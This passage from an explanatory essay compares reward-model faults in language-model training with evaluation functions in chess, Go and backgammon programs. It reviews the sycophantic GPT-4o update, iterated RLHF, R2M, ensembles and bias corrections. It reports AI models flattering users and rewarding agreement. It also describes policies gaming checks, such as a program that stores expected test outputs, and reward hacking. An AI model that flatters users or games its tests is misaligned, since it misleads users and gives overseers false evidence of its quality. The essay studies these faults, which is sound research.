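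The calculation shows how labelers could cause the fault, but Shapira and colleagues did not examine the labelers behind the reward models they tested. They suggest that feedback based on written rules could avoid people's biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It fitted a reward model with readable weights to the preferences of Gemma, a language model told to follow a written constitution. The constitution discouraged sycophancy, yet the fitted reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight.

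Because the researchers could read the weight on sycophancy, they could also change it, just as Deep Blue's team raised its pawn-shelter weights after finding them too low. A larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced how much the language model's ratings of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like it. This method can correct only faults that someone has thought to include as features.

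### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the data were, and had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI gave no measurements of how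 much each change contributed.

The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI tried the new model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

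By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said problems with behaviour could now block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it used feedback.

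The user trial had the same weakness as a test on more positions from *Chess Informant*, because users who like agreeable responses will reward them in training and approve of them again in the trial. The expert testers were more like the masters who told Samuel that his checkers program never kept to a strategy, a fault his measure of agreement could not detect.

This case doesn't fit well with the second prediction, that the worst errors will occur where the optimiser goes but comparisons are rare. The optimiser did move toward agreement, but OpenAI attributed the problem to biased feedback rather than a lack of feedback. More ratings of the same kind would probably have reinforced the bias.

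### New comparisons of the policy's responses

When comparisons are missing, developers can collect them from the responses the policy now produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a large reward model, used in place of human judges, chose the better answer. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model on the results and optimised a policy against it.

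In the first round, the large model's scores for the policy fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). By the fourth round, the scores stayed positive at such distances. The best results came from training on the comparisons from all four rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. When the researchers kept optimising the same policy, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

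One version used only the latest round's comparisons, so its reward model had no more data than in the first round. It still did far better than the first-round version, which supports the third prediction, that comparisons of the optimiser's own output are especially useful. The researchers didn't run a stricter test, which would have set all four rounds against an equal number of comparisons of the original model's responses.

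The gains began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. KataGo's developers had a similar experience, as their program could beat old adversaries but not new ones. Wolf and colleagues did not train an adversary to search for remaining faults, so there may have been more faults than they observed. The same model also produced their labels and judged the results. With human labellers, a fifth round would not correct a habit they all shared.

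Tesauro and Sejnowski added about 800 positions from games that their backgammon network had handled badly to its training data. Their expert could often be sure which move was a blunder, but a labeler comparing two pieces of advice for a reward model may not know which would turn out better.

### R2M: updating without new labels

Collecting new comparisons is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method, R2M, that updates the reward model during training without new labels. The reward model receives the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy's network computes as it processes a response. These change as the policy changes, so they can give the reward model information about how the policy has shifted.

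At each step of R2M, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. R2M then trains a small part of the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. A second loss term spreads the scores apart, much as Nowatzyk's extra term did for Deep Thought.

The researchers compared R2M with a fixed reward model and several other versions. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained policy's responses, corrected for length in the dialogue test.

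| Reward model | Dialogue (Llama 3, 8B) | Summaries (Pythia, 2.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on existing comparisons | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise lowered the dialogue result to 25.4%. R2M's pairwise accuracy on separate comparisons was also higher than the fixed model's, at 78.6% versus 72.3%.

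The results for summaries include evidence against a simple version of the third prediction. Updating only the scoring layer also used the policy's latest responses but produced a worse policy than leaving the reward model fixed, so new responses alone were not enough to improve the policy.

The closest parallel to R2M is training on self-generated shogi positions, where the program being trained also supplied the labels. But a shogi program can search ahead and find that a move it rated highly loses a piece, and R2M has no such check. If the reward model overrates an empty compliment, the compliment becomes the preferred response in the next training pair.

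The improvement is therefore surprising, and the choice of judge may explain part of it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language model judges picked the more agreeable response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Scores from such a judge might not reveal whether R2M had reinforced the same preference.

### Averaging several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models should cancel some of their mistakes if the models make different ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed that these mistakes can differ considerably. They trained 25 reward models for each task from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random starting values. The models' accuracies on held-out data were typically within about a point of each other. But when two models from different pretraining runs chose from the same 16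 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

Comparisons determine a reward model's scores for each prompt only up to an added constant. If each model has its own constant, the median or lowest of the models' scores is meaningless. The researchers therefore first added a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero.

Groups of five reward models were more robust than single models, especially when each came from a different pretraining run. But all five shared some faults. Policies wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for summary quality.

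Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can help. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If each reward model's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6σ². Averaging 100 models reduces it only to 0.505σ². If the errors were independent, averaging two models would reduce it to 0.5σ².

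Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every model gives a response 8 points. Its true quality might be 8, or it might be 5 with every model overrating it by 3. The scores and the disagreement among the models are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality. In a related result, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as a group of models with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on their average score converges on the one that best suits the bias.

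In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the small reward models from all rounds did not significantly improve on using the latest one alone. Averaging helped more with larger reward models.

The Go programs with balanced playouts also relied on errors cancelling, but they had values from a deep search to check against. Reward models trained on the same comparisons have no such check, and they all learn the same labelers' habits.

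### Pairs built to break a false cue

Developers can also create comparisons to correct a fault. To counter a preference for jargon, for example, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had much jargon, had GPT-4o add some to the rejected response, and kept the original winner. Training the reward models on these new pairs changed how often the models disagreed with people.

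| Feature | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The correction worked best for features the models had favoured more often than people did. It made results worse for lists, which the models had favoured about as often as people did, and for agreement, which they had favoured slightly less often.

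Tesauro and Sejnowski's 20 or so hand-made backgammon positions worked the same way, by supplying choices that ordinary data rarely contained. But an expert had decided which move was right in each, whereas in the new pairs the response with the added feature was always labeled the worse one, whether or not a person would have preferred it.

A different correction changes the reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal representations of long correct answers and of short correct answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing length. They then removed that direction from the model's representations before it calculated its score. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

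The same method failed for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to favour a user's wrong answer, but it also made them less likely to favour a right one or had other drawbacks. A programmer who lowers a weight in a chess evaluation function knows which feature it multiplies, but the direction for agreement in a reward model overlaps with information the model needs to judge correctness.

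Developers can also give a reward model calculated features, as Tesauro and Sejnowski did for their backgammon network. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added the response's length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt. Reward models' scores for telling preferred from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This gain in agreement with labelers could come partly from matching their preference for superficial features.

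### Correcting one fault and causing another

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a fixed reward model and subtracted points for each token (a word or part of a word) in a response. They tried two penalty sizes and repeated each run four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
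| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Phrases that express doubt make responses longer, so the penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. The model's score on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed both problems.

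Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training. Over 600 training steps, a frozen reward model with known biases therefore did no detectable harm on these two measures, while the penalty meant to correct it did. This is evidence against treating every known bias as urgent.

Game programmers had the same difficulty when features overlapped. Lowering Crafty's penalty for blocked positions brought its scores closer to annotators' judgments but may have led it into positions that it played badly. Crafty's tuners could see every weight that changed, but a language model can shift toward a feature that nobody is measuring.

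Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably tell a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the test set stay the same while the starting policy varies. The test gives identical results each time, but the trained policies range from better to worse. They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a new fault. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward model, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses. Stockfish's developers similarly require a new network to win matches before they adopt it.

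They also found that one published correction for length bias measured success across prompts, although reinforcement learning depends on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The correction adjusted scores for length using responses to many prompts together, and it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter responses.

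### Rewards from checkable results

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a check. A program earns a reward if it passes its tests, and a proof earns one if a proof checker accepts it. This resembles training on outcomes in games, and it keeps a labeler's liking for lists or flattery from affecting the reward. Shapira and colleagues note that if bad responses still score well, the fault is in the check's specification.

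A pass-or-fail reward can also give the policy too little to learn from, as it did in some of Shang and colleagues' runs without partial credit. Game programs had less trouble with this because in self-play every game that isn't drawn gives one side a win, so even a weak program has many wins to learn from.

Checkable answers also help find faults in ordinary reward models. Because Fein and colleagues knew which answers were correct, they could show that newer reward models penalized long correct answers. Lamparth and colleagues used trivia questions to detect the harm from the length penalty. These cases support the fourth prediction, that faults last longest where no outside result can expose them.

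Other evidence fits that prediction less well. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 still sided with mistaken users on questions with known answers, years after researchers had first reported the problem. Known answers help only if someone uses them to test for a fault and then corrects it. By contrast, OpenAI recognized GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, although no outside result defines how agreeable a chatbot should be. Wide use revealed that extreme fault, but a milder one might have lasted much longer. None of these studies compared how long faults last in code or mathematics with how long they last in advice.

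Policies can also exploit the checks. Suppose a developer tests a sorting program on three lists. A program that stores the three correct outputs and returns them would pass every test without being able to sort. Testing it on new lists would catch this trick, but a policy that trains against the tests for long enough may find others. A proof checker is harder to exploit, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. KataGo's first adversary exploited even the rules of Go, by getting KataGo to pass early.

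Much of what people ask a language model to do can't be checked. A program can verify the arithmetic in a household budget, but it can't determine whether a reply should encourage or challenge someone who is thinking of leaving a job. OpenAI's account lists what its reward signals are meant to measure, including whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Of these, only correctness can often be determined without relying on someone's judgement.
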